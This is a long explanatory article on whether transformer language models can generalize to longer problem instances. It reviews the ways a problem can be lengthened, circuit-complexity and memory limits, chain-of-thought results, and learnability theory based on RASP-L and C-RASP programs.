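# Can an AI that generalizes solve problems of any length, and does lengthening a problem test generalization?

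## What it means to make a problem longer

In machine learning, a model generalizes when it gives correct answers on cases that were not in its training data. Length generalization means solving instances of a problem that are longer than any in the training data. People often assume that a model that has really learned how to solve a problem can solve it at any length, so a model that fails on long versions never learned it. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from evidence that making models larger is probably not enough for them to do arithmetic at arbitrary lengths, and infers that the models "fail to learn the general algorithms". Some people extend the idea to AI as a whole. In a personal note published by METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, one of its researchers sees a good argument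 that artificial general intelligence would have no limit on the length of the tasks it can do.

In this literature, a problem is a general task, such as adding two whole numbers, and an instance is a single case of it, such as 47 + 85. Testers make a problem longer by raising the instance size, such as the number of digits in the numbers being added or the number of disks in a puzzle. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) uses a typical set-up. It trains on adding binary numbers with fewer than 20 digits each, then tests on numbers with 20 to 60 digits. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right.

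Addition also shows how a rule can stay fixed while the work grows. The school method goes column by column from the right. Each column has two digits and perhaps a carried 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, so a table with 200 entries is enough to determine what to write down and what to carry. The same table works whether the numbers have three digits or three thousand, and only the number of columns grows. Memorizing every sum instead quickly becomes infeasible, because there are a million pairs of three-digit numbers (counting those with leading zeros) and 10<sup>40</sup> pairs of twenty-digit numbers.

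### Five premises

So a learner who has the table can add numbers of any length, or so it seems. In fact the conclusion needs five premises:

1. The model has learned a rule and not a set of cases.
2. The rule is the same at every size.
3. The model has the memory and the steps to run the rule on the longer instance.
4. Its errors stay under control as the run gets longer.
5. The longer version demands no new skill.

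If all five hold, the model solves the longer instance. If the model fails, at least one of them is false, but the failure alone does not show which. Concluding that the model never learned the rule requires separate grounds for believing the other four.

It is easy to find cases where only one premise fails. The formula n² + n + 41 yields a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it yields 1681, which is 41 × 41. A learner who picked up this formula from small cases would have a rule that works for those cases but does not produce primes at every size. Similarly, a clerk who has learned addition but makes a random error in one column out of a hundred, on average, will get most hundred-column sums wrong.

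The premise about memory and steps depends most on how the model works internally. Most language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions in the text in parallel, so the number of operations the model can perform one after another in a single pass does not grow with the length of the input. A chain of thought loosens this limit because the model writes intermediate steps before its answer and can read them back, and each written step adds another pass through the layers. The input and the written steps all take up room in the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once.

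Long work does not always require a long text, however. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), which covers AI agents (models that act through software tools), treats the two as logically independent, because the software around a model can summarize or discard intermediate results, at some risk to correctness. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports Sudoku experiments that used summaries in this way. Total reasoning varied by orders of magnitude between training and test, while each segment stayed about as long as before. This is still a way of doing longer work, but the paper rates it as much simpler than length generalization. That seems right, since the model never had to handle a segment much longer than those it trained on.

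### Why length became a test

When a model answers a problem correctly, it may have seen the answer before. Testing it on a problem longer than any in its training set rules this out, because it can't have memorized that problem. Every training set is finite and so has a longest example, and Xiao and Liu (2025) point out in *Generalizing Reasoning Problems to Longer Lengths* that a longer one can always turn up later. For this reason, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues study length generalization in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* to find out when transformers learn the true algorithm for a task, and the field treats it as diagnostic of a real algorithm, as opposed to shortcuts that work only at certain lengths, as Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) report in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*. Length generalization would also be useful in practice, because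 a model that could learn from short examples alone would not need long ones, which are scarce. Anil and colleagues show that the number of examples falls steeply with length both in an archive of formal proofs and in a standard set of worked mathematics solutions.

Passing a test on longer problems is stronger evidence about whether a model generalizes than failing one. Xiao and Liu prove that infinitely many functions match the correct one on all inputs up to a given length and differ from it on longer ones, so short examples can't identify the right function unless the learner has some built-in bias. A model may therefore learn a rule that fits every example but fails on inputs one digit longer. Whether this happens can depend on details of the training. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which models of very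 different sizes, trained on 15-digit addition, could not add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30 digits did carry over to 60, although the rule for addition was the same in both cases.

Developers of commercial models seldom publish their training data, so outsiders do not know how long the longest training example was. Testing such a model on larger and larger instances shows how its success rate falls with size, but this may not test length generalization in the strict sense, because the model may have trained on instances just as long.

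The idea behind the test comes from linguistics and is much older than language models. A speaker has a finite memory but can apparently form and understand any number of new sentences, so the speaker must have rules for building them out of known parts. Noam Chomsky popularized this view and traced it to Wilhelm von Humboldt, who wrote that language makes infinite use of finite means. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, called this capacity productivity and used it to argue against the neural networks of their day. They compared knowing a language to knowing addition, which covers an unbounded number of sums, and observed that anyone who assumes such a capacity cannot explain it by a stored list of inputs and outputs. But they also held that limited resources can keep people from fully applying a rule they know. People often do better with language when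 they have more time or a pencil and paper, which suggests that they fail on long sentences because of limited memory and attention rather than ignorance of grammar. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland were unpersuaded, and pointed to how badly people cope with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn in the end treated productivity as unsettled and rested their case on a weaker property, that whoever can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, made productivity one of five tests for neural networks, which they trained on shorter sequences and tested on longer ones. They grant that productivity is more disputed than the weaker property, since nobody can prove that a natural language contains infinitely many sentences.

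### Four ways to lengthen a problem

Adding digits to a sum is a tidy way to make a problem longer. Testers use at least four methods of lengthening problems, which challenge different premises.

One way to make a problem longer is to repeat independent pieces, such as by setting a hundred two-digit sums instead of one. No sum needs the answer to any other, so a hundred people could finish the sheet in the time one person takes to do a single sum. If every answer must be right, the longer sheet mainly tests control of errors. To a lesser degree it tests memory, since the whole sheet has to be stored. Many people would not call this a longer problem. METR does not count ten short math problems as one longer one, according to *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, a post that draws on its author's experience there. In practice the pieces are rarely quite independent. Wang, Bai and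 colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthen some of their agent tasks by joining several into one, and they count the steps of the parts plus an allowance for coordination. For example, a robot that stacks cubes and then lines up spheres should check that the cubes are still standing before it starts on the spheres.

A tester can also extend a chain of dependent steps. Anil and colleagues use short computer programs in which each line sets a variable to true or false based on earlier lines, and the model has to give the value on the last line. Serial depth is the number of steps that must be done in order because each needs the result of the one before. Raising it makes the premise about memory and steps harder to meet, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It also makes error control harder than repetition does, since one wrong value can spoil everything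 after it. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to illustrate the difference between repetition and serial depth. Solving many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as solving one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

Serial depth is a property of the problem, not of the method used to solve it. In school addition, each column needs the carry from the column to its right, but the adding circuits in computers work out the carries in far fewer stages than there are columns. Whether a test problem counts as longer also depends on whether the tester measures operations or serial depth. The transformers that Anil and colleagues trained in 2022 did well on programs with more operations than they had seen, as long as the longest chain of dependencies was no longer than in training. These models generalized to more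 operations, but the programs did not require greater serial depth.

Benchmark builders often confuse how much work a task takes with how deep it is. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) examined 734 tasks from six collections in which an agent types commands into a computer and reads the output. They define work as the number of operations a task takes, and depth as the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one output before choosing the next command. To estimate depth, they told agents their turn limit, stopped them when they reached it, and looked for the smallest limit at which any run succeeded. Of the machine-written tasks that their main test model could solve, 94% needed three turns or fewer, and in many the agent sent all its commands at once without reading any output. These estimates depend on the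 two models they used, and a better model might need even fewer turns.

The number of steps a model takes is not a reliable measure of a problem's length either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. Wang and colleagues instead define length as the fewest actions needed to complete the task. By this definition, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, even if an agent takes more actions.

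A problem can also become longer because there are more possibilities to search. A combination lock with three dials of ten digits has a thousand settings, and one with six dials has a million. The rule "try every setting" is short and correct for both locks, but a solver with enough steps for the first can run out on the second. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) describes the general case, in which exactly one sequence of L actions succeeds, each step offers A actions, and nothing signals progress. A blind attempt then succeeds with probability A<sup>−L</sup>, which shrinks exponentially as L grows. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, however, the six-dial lock takes at most sixty tries. Without the clicks, a solver who opened the small lock by brute force needs a cleverer method for the large one, which casts doubt on the premise that a longer problem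 requires no new skills. Liu and colleagues add that for the hardest search problems, the obstacle is the exponential amount of computation rather than its serial depth.

Last, a tester can set a more ambitious goal, such as writing a whole software library instead of one function. The library is not a larger instance of the same problem, and no single rule covers both jobs. This weakens the premise that a longer problem requires no new skills. According to *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, a one-minute programming task may be a ten-line function with an obvious right answer, an eight-hour task requires taste in design, and a month-long one probably involves talking to the people who want the software. Someone with eight hours to improve a machine-learning experiment also has to ration time and computing power, which hardly comes up in a five-minute task. The post also attributes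 some failures to accumulated small mistakes, so a tester can't tell from a failed project alone whether the model lacked a skill or made too many slips.

To put a number on such goals, testers usually use the time people take to achieve them. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether this gives a single scale of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it is unclear in what sense the voyage was three-fifths as hard.

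## Theory: what a model of fixed size can compute on inputs of any length

Without training anything, mathematicians can study one of the five premises, that the model has enough memory and steps. They ask whether any setting of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would solve a problem at every length. If none would, every model of that design fails on long enough instances, even if it has the right rule.

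### Answering in one pass

Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in places 1 to 5, and the problem is a list of swaps. Swapping places 1 and 2 turns ABCDE into BACDE. Swapping places 2 and 3 then gives BCADE, and swapping places 1 and 5 gives ECADB. There are 120 possible arrangements and 10 possible swaps, so, as with addition, one table of 1,200 entries is enough for a list of any length.

A transformer that has to answer immediately cannot take these steps one at a time if the list is long, because its number of layers is fixed. It could save steps by combining swaps. For example, swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 is the same as a single move that sends the object in place 1 to place 3 and shifts the other two one place to the left. If every layer merged neighboring pairs of moves, ten layers would reduce a thousand swaps to one move, and twenty layers would reduce a million.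 The serial depth of the problem is therefore at most about the logarithm of the number of swaps. But this depth still seems to grow without limit as the list gets longer, while the number of layers stays the same.

Theorists treat one pass of a transformer as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. The basic proof replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit and joins the pieces. Since the number of layers is constant, so is the depth of the whole circuit. Every problem a transformer can solve in one pass therefore belongs to a class called TC<sup>0</sup>, whose problems can be solved by constant-depth circuits with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The class NC<sup>1</sup>, which is at least as large, lets the depth grow with the logarithm of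 the input length.

David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC<sup>1</sup>. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) conclude from this that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track these rearrangements in one pass at every length, provided that TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> are different. Most specialists believe they are, but nobody has proved it. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it is not even known whether TC<sup>0</sup> contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some power of the input length. Circuits of constant depth can track rearrangements of four or fewer objects, even though the puzzle looks the same as it does with five.

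The theorem doesn't give the length at which a model fails. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this length for small transformers that had to track the arrangement of five objects through a list of moves. The task used the 60 arrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. The researchers trained the models to predict the correct arrangement after every move, so a lack of feedback can't explain the failures. Two-layer models kept track for about 8 moves, four-layer models for about 30, and eight-layer models for about 110, which was close to the length of the longest lists tested.

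Eight layers thus handled far more than eight moves, so the models must have combined some of the moves. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* proves that any table-driven problem of this kind can be solved with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input length. With ideal weights, a model with dozens of layers could therefore track very long lists in one pass. If the assumption holds, the limit exists, but it may lie well beyond the lengths anyone tests.

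*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives upper bounds on the depth of Google's Gemma 3 language models. Depth here is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, in which each operation depends on the one before, within a single pass of the model. For the largest model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log<sub>2</sub> T, where T is the length of the text in tokens (words or pieces of words). That comes to 11,662 at the maximum length, and doubling the text adds 20. One step of reasoning presumably takes many such operations.

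In practice, language models can do only a few steps of reasoning without writing them down. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models a list of connections that formed several equally long branches from a central point. The models had to name the first point on the way from the center to a target at the end of one branch, which requires tracing that branch. With written reasoning turned off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (March 2026) did detectably better than guessing on problems that needed up to seven steps. Newer models may well manage more steps.

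### Writing the steps down

With a chain of thought, the model can write out the new arrangement of the five objects after every swap, so each pass needs only one lookup in the table.

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any circuit with T gates, some transformer can reproduce it in T written steps. At each step, the model looks up the next gate's type and which earlier values feed into it, fetches those values, computes the result and writes it down. They also trained transformers on the five objects. Without a chain, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing one number out of five. Some models received the correct intermediate arrangements as training targets but could not write them down and read them back. These models also did poorly, so the chain helped by more than providing extra information in training.

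*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much a chain adds depends on how its length grows with the input length n. If it grows only with the logarithm of n, the model gains little or nothing. Li and colleagues explain that a chain this short has few enough possible versions for a shallow circuit to check them all in parallel. Ten binary symbols, for example, have only 1,024 versions. With about n steps, a transformer can solve every problem that can be solved with a fixed table and a fixed number of states, including the one with five objects. About n² steps are enough to decide whether a network of one-way streets has a route between two points. If the number of steps can grow as any power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

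Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, found the same contrast for arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations, both using whole numbers that wrap around at a prime, as hours do on a clock. If TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve either kind of problem without written steps unless its width grows faster than any power of the problem's length. With written steps, five layers of constant width are enough for the expressions and four for the equations. The transformers they trained to write out steps also did well on inputs longer than those in training.

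These results do not strictly describe a single fixed model for every length. Merrill and Sabharwal let the numbers inside the model have more digits as the text gets longer, and Li and colleagues allow a different, slightly wider model for each input length. The number of digits and the width grow only with the logarithm of the length, so these changes hardly matter in practice. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* lets the number of layers and the width grow at this rate instead, and argues that a common 16-bit number format would then be enough for texts of up to about 10<sup>38</sup> tokens.

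He and colleagues tested how much trained models depend on their written reasoning. They let four open models write out their reasoning, replaced it with filler, and forced an immediate answer. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, kept the most accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, a harder mathematics competition, its accuracy fell by 82 points. Its developers trained it to reason in writing, so the test may understate how well it could do if trained to answer immediately.

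### Running out of memory

A transformer can look back at everything it has read and written, so its memory grows with the text. It compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the total work grows with the square of the length. State space models, such as Mamba, avoid this growth by keeping a memory of fixed size. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2026) prove that these models can't solve what they call truly long-form generation problems on their own.

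The proof works by counting possible answers. A memory of 100 bits has 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Once the model has read the question, everything it writes depends only on the state of its memory and on chance, so it can't reliably produce more than about 10<sup>30</sup> different answers. But adding two 31-digit numbers can give more than 10<sup>31</sup> different sums. A chain of thought doesn't help, because the model writes it from the same memory.

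Malach and colleagues call a problem long-form if the number of different answers needed to cover some share α of the cases grows without limit as instances get larger. A model with fixed memory then has an error rate of at least 1 − α on all large enough instances. For sums of random numbers, α can be arbitrarily small, so the error rate approaches 100%. Again, the theorem does not give a particular length at which errors must begin. By the same count, a memory of a million bits would rule out success only for numbers of more than about 300,000 digits. The theorem also covers transformers that look back only a fixed distance. Every transformer in use has a limited context window, so unlimited memory is an idealization for transformers as well.

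Tools can supply the missing memory. One tool call is not enough, because the model must still write the whole answer from its fixed memory afterwards. If it can call tools any number of times, it can read and write external storage one symbol at a time, as a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) does with its tape. Malach and colleagues prove that a simple learner can then generalize to any length on any long-form problem that a computer can solve, given suitable training examples that spell out the whole procedure. This learner works by matching strings rather than by ordinary neural network training.

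The experiments used ordinary training. A Mamba model learned addition from worked examples with numbers of up to five digits. The examples showed each step of moving two pointers along the numbers, reading the digit under each and keeping track of the carry. The model then added 1,000-digit numbers without error. It did less well on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a pile of disks from one rod to another. After training on up to eight disks, the best of ten runs solved 49% of instances with twelve. Twelve disks take at least 4,095 moves, about 16 times the 255 needed for eight.

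Summaries are another way to work with limited memory. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* analyzes models that write a segment of reasoning, summarize their progress, and continue from the summary alone. In its construction, the required model size depends on how much memory the computation uses, not on how long it runs. In its Sudoku experiments, six-layer models imitated a search procedure that tries digits and backtracks from dead ends, with 512 tokens of work per segment. Six-layer models that kept all their work in one text did badly when trained on puzzles needing up to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers solved this problem, but increasing numerical precision did not.

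A larger model that wrote summaries was trained only on puzzles needing at most 4,096 tokens, but it solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which each took one to nine million tokens. This works because a Sudoku grid has 81 cells however long the search takes, so the summary never has to grow. Summaries of fixed size would not be enough for adding million-digit numbers, because the model has to store more as the numbers get longer, but external storage can grow with the problem.

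### Solutions that training does not find

Impossibility theorems apply to every transformer, however it was trained. Positive theorems show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. For example, a study by He and colleagues included a second tracking problem, with 60 possible answers, that a circuit of constant depth can solve. Their four-layer models without a chain of thought still scored only about 25% on lists of 128 moves. The models had worked out the part of the answer that does not depend on the order of the moves, then guessed among the four remaining candidates.

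Training can also fail to find an efficient chain. When He and colleagues trained models on the five objects to write the arrangement only at intervals, accuracy stayed at chance for every interval they tried. Lack of depth probably wasn't the reason, at least for short intervals, because four-layer models had tracked about 30 moves without a chain. In the experiments with addition and external storage, the transformers failed to apply what they had learned to much longer numbers, although transformers are in theory the more powerful design.

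A model can fail even when its prompt contains the complete rule. In a test by He and colleagues, the prompt described the five-object problem to Qwen3-32B as a series of rotations and listed the result of each rotation from every starting position. The model, which could write out its reasoning, was right 62% of the time with four rotations, 29% with eight, and at most 7.5% on longer lists. It did not have to discover the rule, and in theory a chain of thought gives a transformer enough serial depth for far more than twelve rotations, so the more likely cause is mistakes in carrying out the steps.

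The method a model learns also depends on the lengths of its training examples. Xu and colleagues further trained existing language models on the branching networks, rewarding only a correct final answer. Models trained only on problems with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Models trained on five-step problems learned a method that also worked on problems with up to eight steps, though less reliably as the number of steps grew. Earlier researchers trained small transformers on a mix of short and long problems, and these models learned to handle at least 15 steps in a single pass.

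## Theory: when short examples settle how a model behaves on long ones

A model with enough memory and steps for long instances still has to learn the right rule from short ones. Xiao and Liu proved that short examples cannot single out that rule unless the learner also prefers some rules to others, and theorists usually assume that it prefers simple ones. Whether this preference is enough depends on what counts as simple for a transformer and on how long the examples must be before every equally simple wrong rule fails on at least one.

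### Seven strings that settle a rule

A machine with two states can apply certain rules that accept some strings of 0s and 1s and reject the rest. The machine starts in one state, reads one symbol at a time, and after each symbol either stays in its current state or switches, according to a fixed table. Its final state determines whether it accepts the string. One such rule is "the string has an odd number of 1s", which the machine can apply by switching at every 1. Another is "the string has at least one 1", which it can apply by switching at the first 1 and then staying in that state.

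These two rules agree on every string of length 0 or 1, but they disagree on 11. Any two different rules of this kind disagree on some string of at most two symbols. The empty string shows whether the starting state accepts. The strings 0 and 1 show which symbols change that answer by moving the machine to its other state. If neither does, the machine gives the same answer for every string. If 0 does, for example, then 00 and 01 show what each symbol does in the other state. The answers for the seven strings of length 0, 1 and 2 therefore identify one rule among the 26 that two-state machines can express. A learner who has seen those answers and knows that the rule is one of the 26 will be right about strings of any length.

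In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) prove that example strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough to learn how a machine with up to c states behaves on strings of any length. Their learner tries rules from simplest to most complex and returns the first one that fits all the examples. They also prove that no other learner can guarantee success with shorter examples. The limit on states is necessary because a machine with more states can follow one rule for the first two symbols and a different one after that.

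The length complexity of a class of rules, for a given limit on their size, is the smallest length such that any two different rules disagree on at least one string of that length or shorter. For two-state machines it is 2. The definition assumes that the learner sees every string up to that length, which quickly becomes unrealistic. For machines with 100 states, the length complexity is at most 198, but there are almost 10<sup>60</sup> binary strings of up to 198 symbols.

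### Short programs for transformers

Parity, the rule about odd numbers of 1s, is about as simple as a rule can be when measured by its number of states. But when Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to answer parity questions directly, the models did no better than chance on strings five symbols longer than those in training. A theory of what transformers learn therefore needs another measure of simplicity.

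Zhou and colleagues proposed the length of a program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, which is a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. Each line of a RASP-L program corresponds to at most one transformer layer. Programs have no loops, and each line works on the whole sequence at once, either changing every symbol separately or letting each position gather information from earlier ones, as a transformer does through attention. A program may compare two positions or move one place forward or back, but not do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input. A model that has learned to halve position numbers up to 20 has no obvious way to halve 50.

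According to the RASP-L conjecture, a transformer that fits its training data is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a single transformer can do the task at every length, its method is simple enough to write in RASP-L, and the training data rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths. The last condition matters in practice. Transformers that learned to count from one number to another could do so over much longer ranges, but not if all the training sequences had the same length.

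The conjecture predicts different results for two versions of copying. If no symbol occurs twice in a string, a model can find the symbol it has just written in the original and write the one that follows it, which works at any length. If the string contains only a's and b's, the symbol just written occurs in many places, so the model has to keep track of its exact position. Zhou and colleagues found that transformers generalized when copying strings without repeats but not strings made up of only two symbols. Transformers also generalized in counting, sorting and finding the most frequent symbol, which have short programs, but not in parity or ordinary addition, for which the researchers could not write a short program.

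Seven tasks is a small sample, and failing to write a program does not prove that none exists. The experiments that changed a task's format are stronger evidence, because the conjecture predicted their results. Parity and addition became learnable when the new format allowed a short program. For parity, the model wrote down whether the count so far was odd or even, with labels to help it find its place. When models had to write out steps for finding the most frequent symbol, they did worse, as expected, because writing the steps requires a more complicated program than giving only the answer.

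Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, explain more generally why some written steps help. In their idealized model, length generalization occurs when each new token depends on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens, however long the text is. A direct answer to a parity question depends on every symbol in the string, but each written step depends only on the previous step and one new symbol. Xiao and Liu's condition for reasoning problems is similar in that, roughly, each written step must follow from a fixed number of short stretches of text, so that a finite set of examples can cover every possible combination. In school addition, these stretches hold two digits and a carry, so a table with 200 entries is enough.

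A model can also run the same layers repeatedly instead of writing steps down. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) gives programs for parity, addition and copying that repeat a block of RASP-L instructions, with more repetitions for longer inputs. In its experiments, transformers that repeated their layers this way generalized to longer inputs better than the alternatives.

### Programs that count

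Zhou and colleagues did not define RASP-L precisely enough for anyone to prove that a task has no RASP-L program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses C-RASP, a related language with exact rules. At each position, a C-RASP program can check the current symbol and count how many positions so far meet some condition. It can also add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine conditions with "and" and "not".

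For example, a three-line program decides whether a string has more a's than b's, a task that theorists call majority:

1. Let A be the number of a's so far.
2. Let B be the number of b's so far.
3. Answer yes if A is greater than B.

On the string abaab, the program computes these values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | a | a | b |
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
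| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Answer | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

The answer for the whole string is the one at the last position. The same three lines work for a string of any length. They suit a transformer because attention can find the share of a's by averaging over all positions at once.

Parity also starts with a count, but a C-RASP program can't divide that count by two and look at the remainder. It can compare the count with another count or with a fixed number, so it could check for 0, 2, 4 and so on, but a finite program can hold only a finite list. Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program can compute parity for inputs of every length, even if it may look a fixed number of places back and use repeating patterns of positions, such as odd and even.

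Another task outside C-RASP is to decide whether the last symbol other than e in a string of a, b and e was b. A machine with two states can do this by ignoring every e. Carrying in addition has the same form. A column whose digits add up to 8 or less never produces a carry, a column with 10 or more always does, and a column with exactly 9 produces one only if it received one. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) attributes transformers' persistent errors on flip-flop, a similar memory task, to that task's lack of a C-RASP program.

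Huang and colleagues connect C-RASP to learning through an idealized learner. At stage n, the learner considers every transformer that can take inputs of up to n symbols and gives the right output on all inputs of up to n/2 symbols. Among these, it picks one whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The score increases with the number of layers, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It is also higher for attention that depends on position and reaches far back, since such attention may never come up on short inputs.

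If a C-RASP program exists for the task, then from some stage N<sub>0</sub> on, every transformer this learner picks is right on all inputs of up to n symbols, twice the length of its examples. The reason is much the same as with the seven strings. The limit on complexity leaves only finitely many methods, and every wrong method gives a wrong answer at some length, which rules it out.

Under the theorem's exact condition, the learner succeeds, with its complexity score staying bounded, if and only if a "limit transformer" can do the task. A limit transformer is a mathematical device that accepts input of any length and can use position only in local or repeating patterns. Every C-RASP program translates into a limit transformer, but no one knows whether the reverse is true. So the lack of a C-RASP program does not prove that the learner will fail.

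For some tasks, Huang and colleagues close this gap with an argument about memory. To process the second half of an input, a limit transformer needs only a summary of the first half, whose size grows with the logarithm of the input length. Copying an arbitrary string requires the entire first half, so no limit transformer can do it at every length. They also show that no limit transformer can add numbers of every length. On such tasks, the learner may still generalize from length n/2 to length n, but it fails if the test inputs are long enough compared with the training inputs.

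The guarantee holds only "in the limit", so the theorem gives no value for N<sub>0</sub>. The necessary training length could be 50 symbols or a number with a million digits.

### How long the examples must be

To get a number, theorists look for a formula that bounds the length complexity. Chen and colleagues prove that a computable bound exists exactly when a computer can decide, for any two programs, whether they accept the same strings. With such a bound, a computer can compare two programs by running both on every string up to that length. Conversely, a computer that can tell whether two programs are equivalent can go through all pairs up to a given size, find the shortest string on which each non-equivalent pair disagrees, and use the length of the longest of these strings as the bound.

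Chen and colleagues found bounds for some restricted C-RASP programs. If the program has one layer of counting and no constant larger than T, strings of up to a constant times T² symbols are enough to settle how it behaves on longer ones. Majority is such a program with T = 2, since it checks whether twice the number of a's exceeds the length. For their restricted programs with two layers, the bound grows as a power of T, and the exponent depends on the number of comparisons in the first layer.

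Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that no computable bound exists for C-RASP in general, even for programs with two layers of counting. Their proof uses a result known since 1970, that no general method can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers (Hilbert's tenth problem).

The proof turns equations into strings. For example, this string represents 2 × 3 = 6:

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

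It has two x's, three y's and six z's, and the capital letters are separate symbols for bookkeeping. At each y, the program checks that the z's so far outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's. At each Y, it checks that there are as many z's as Z's. Each block therefore has as many z's as there are x's, so the number of z's is the number of x's times the number of y's. These checks all compare counts, which C-RASP allows. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues join such pieces into a program that accepts a string only if its counts solve a given equation.

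If the equation has no solution, the program accepts nothing, like a program that always answers no. With a computable bound on the length complexity, a computer could calculate how far to search before concluding that there is no solution, which would solve Hilbert's problem. So the training length that is enough for every program of a given size must grow faster than any computable function of that size.

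No general procedure can therefore certify that a model of this kind has seen long enough examples, even when the task's complexity has a known limit. But the theorem concerns the worst programs of each size, and its proof uses programs that encode equations, so it does not make majority any harder to learn.

Izzo, Nichani and Lee found bounds for certain transformers with one or two layers, including an exponential bound for two layers. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues explain that this does not contradict their own theorem, because the two-layer model does not allow abrupt jumps in the functions it applies at each position. C-RASP seems to need such jumps, because one more a in a million symbols can change which letter has the majority while hardly changing the share of a's.

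C-RASP also corresponds to transformers whose attention becomes more precise as the input gets longer, whereas real computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits. If a transformer rounds numbers inside attention too, it can count only up to some threshold. There is then a computable bound on how long the examples need to be, and it is exponential in the precision and size of the model. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that this bound can't be much lower in the worst case. For example, the rule "accept if there are at least 2<sup>20</sup> a's" is short to write down, but it gives the same answer as "never accept" on every string of fewer than 1,048,576 symbols, so no learner can tell the two apart from shorter examples.

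For a real language model, this establishes that some finite training length would be enough, but not that anyone could train on it. With thousands of dimensions in each layer, an exponential bound is far longer than any text. The theory also implies that a fixed-precision transformer can't compute majority at every length, but trained transformers do generalize on majority at the lengths researchers have tested.

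### Longer examples and more examples

A bound on length does not determine how many examples the learner needs. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) discuss a case that seems to contradict the C-RASP theory in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*. If a string may contain at most k a's, a C-RASP program can decide whether the number of a's is even by listing all the even numbers up to k. The theory then predicts length generalization, but transformers fail in experiments even when k is 50.

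Zetzsche and colleagues suggest that the models need too many examples. In their analysis, the number of strings that is enough for this task grows exponentially with k. For checking whether there are more than k a's, the number grows only as a power of k, and in their experiments models generalized much better on this second task. The difference comes from the length of the program. A list of all the even numbers up to k gets long quickly, but a program needs only a few digits to write k. The explanation fits the failures, but it does not prove that parity needs so many examples, because the analysis shows only how many are enough and fewer might do.

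Their bound is still a large improvement on the previous one, which was doubly exponential in the size of the program. It uses the fact that strings that distinguish two programs can be very repetitive. A million a's in a row is a long string with a short description, and there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings.

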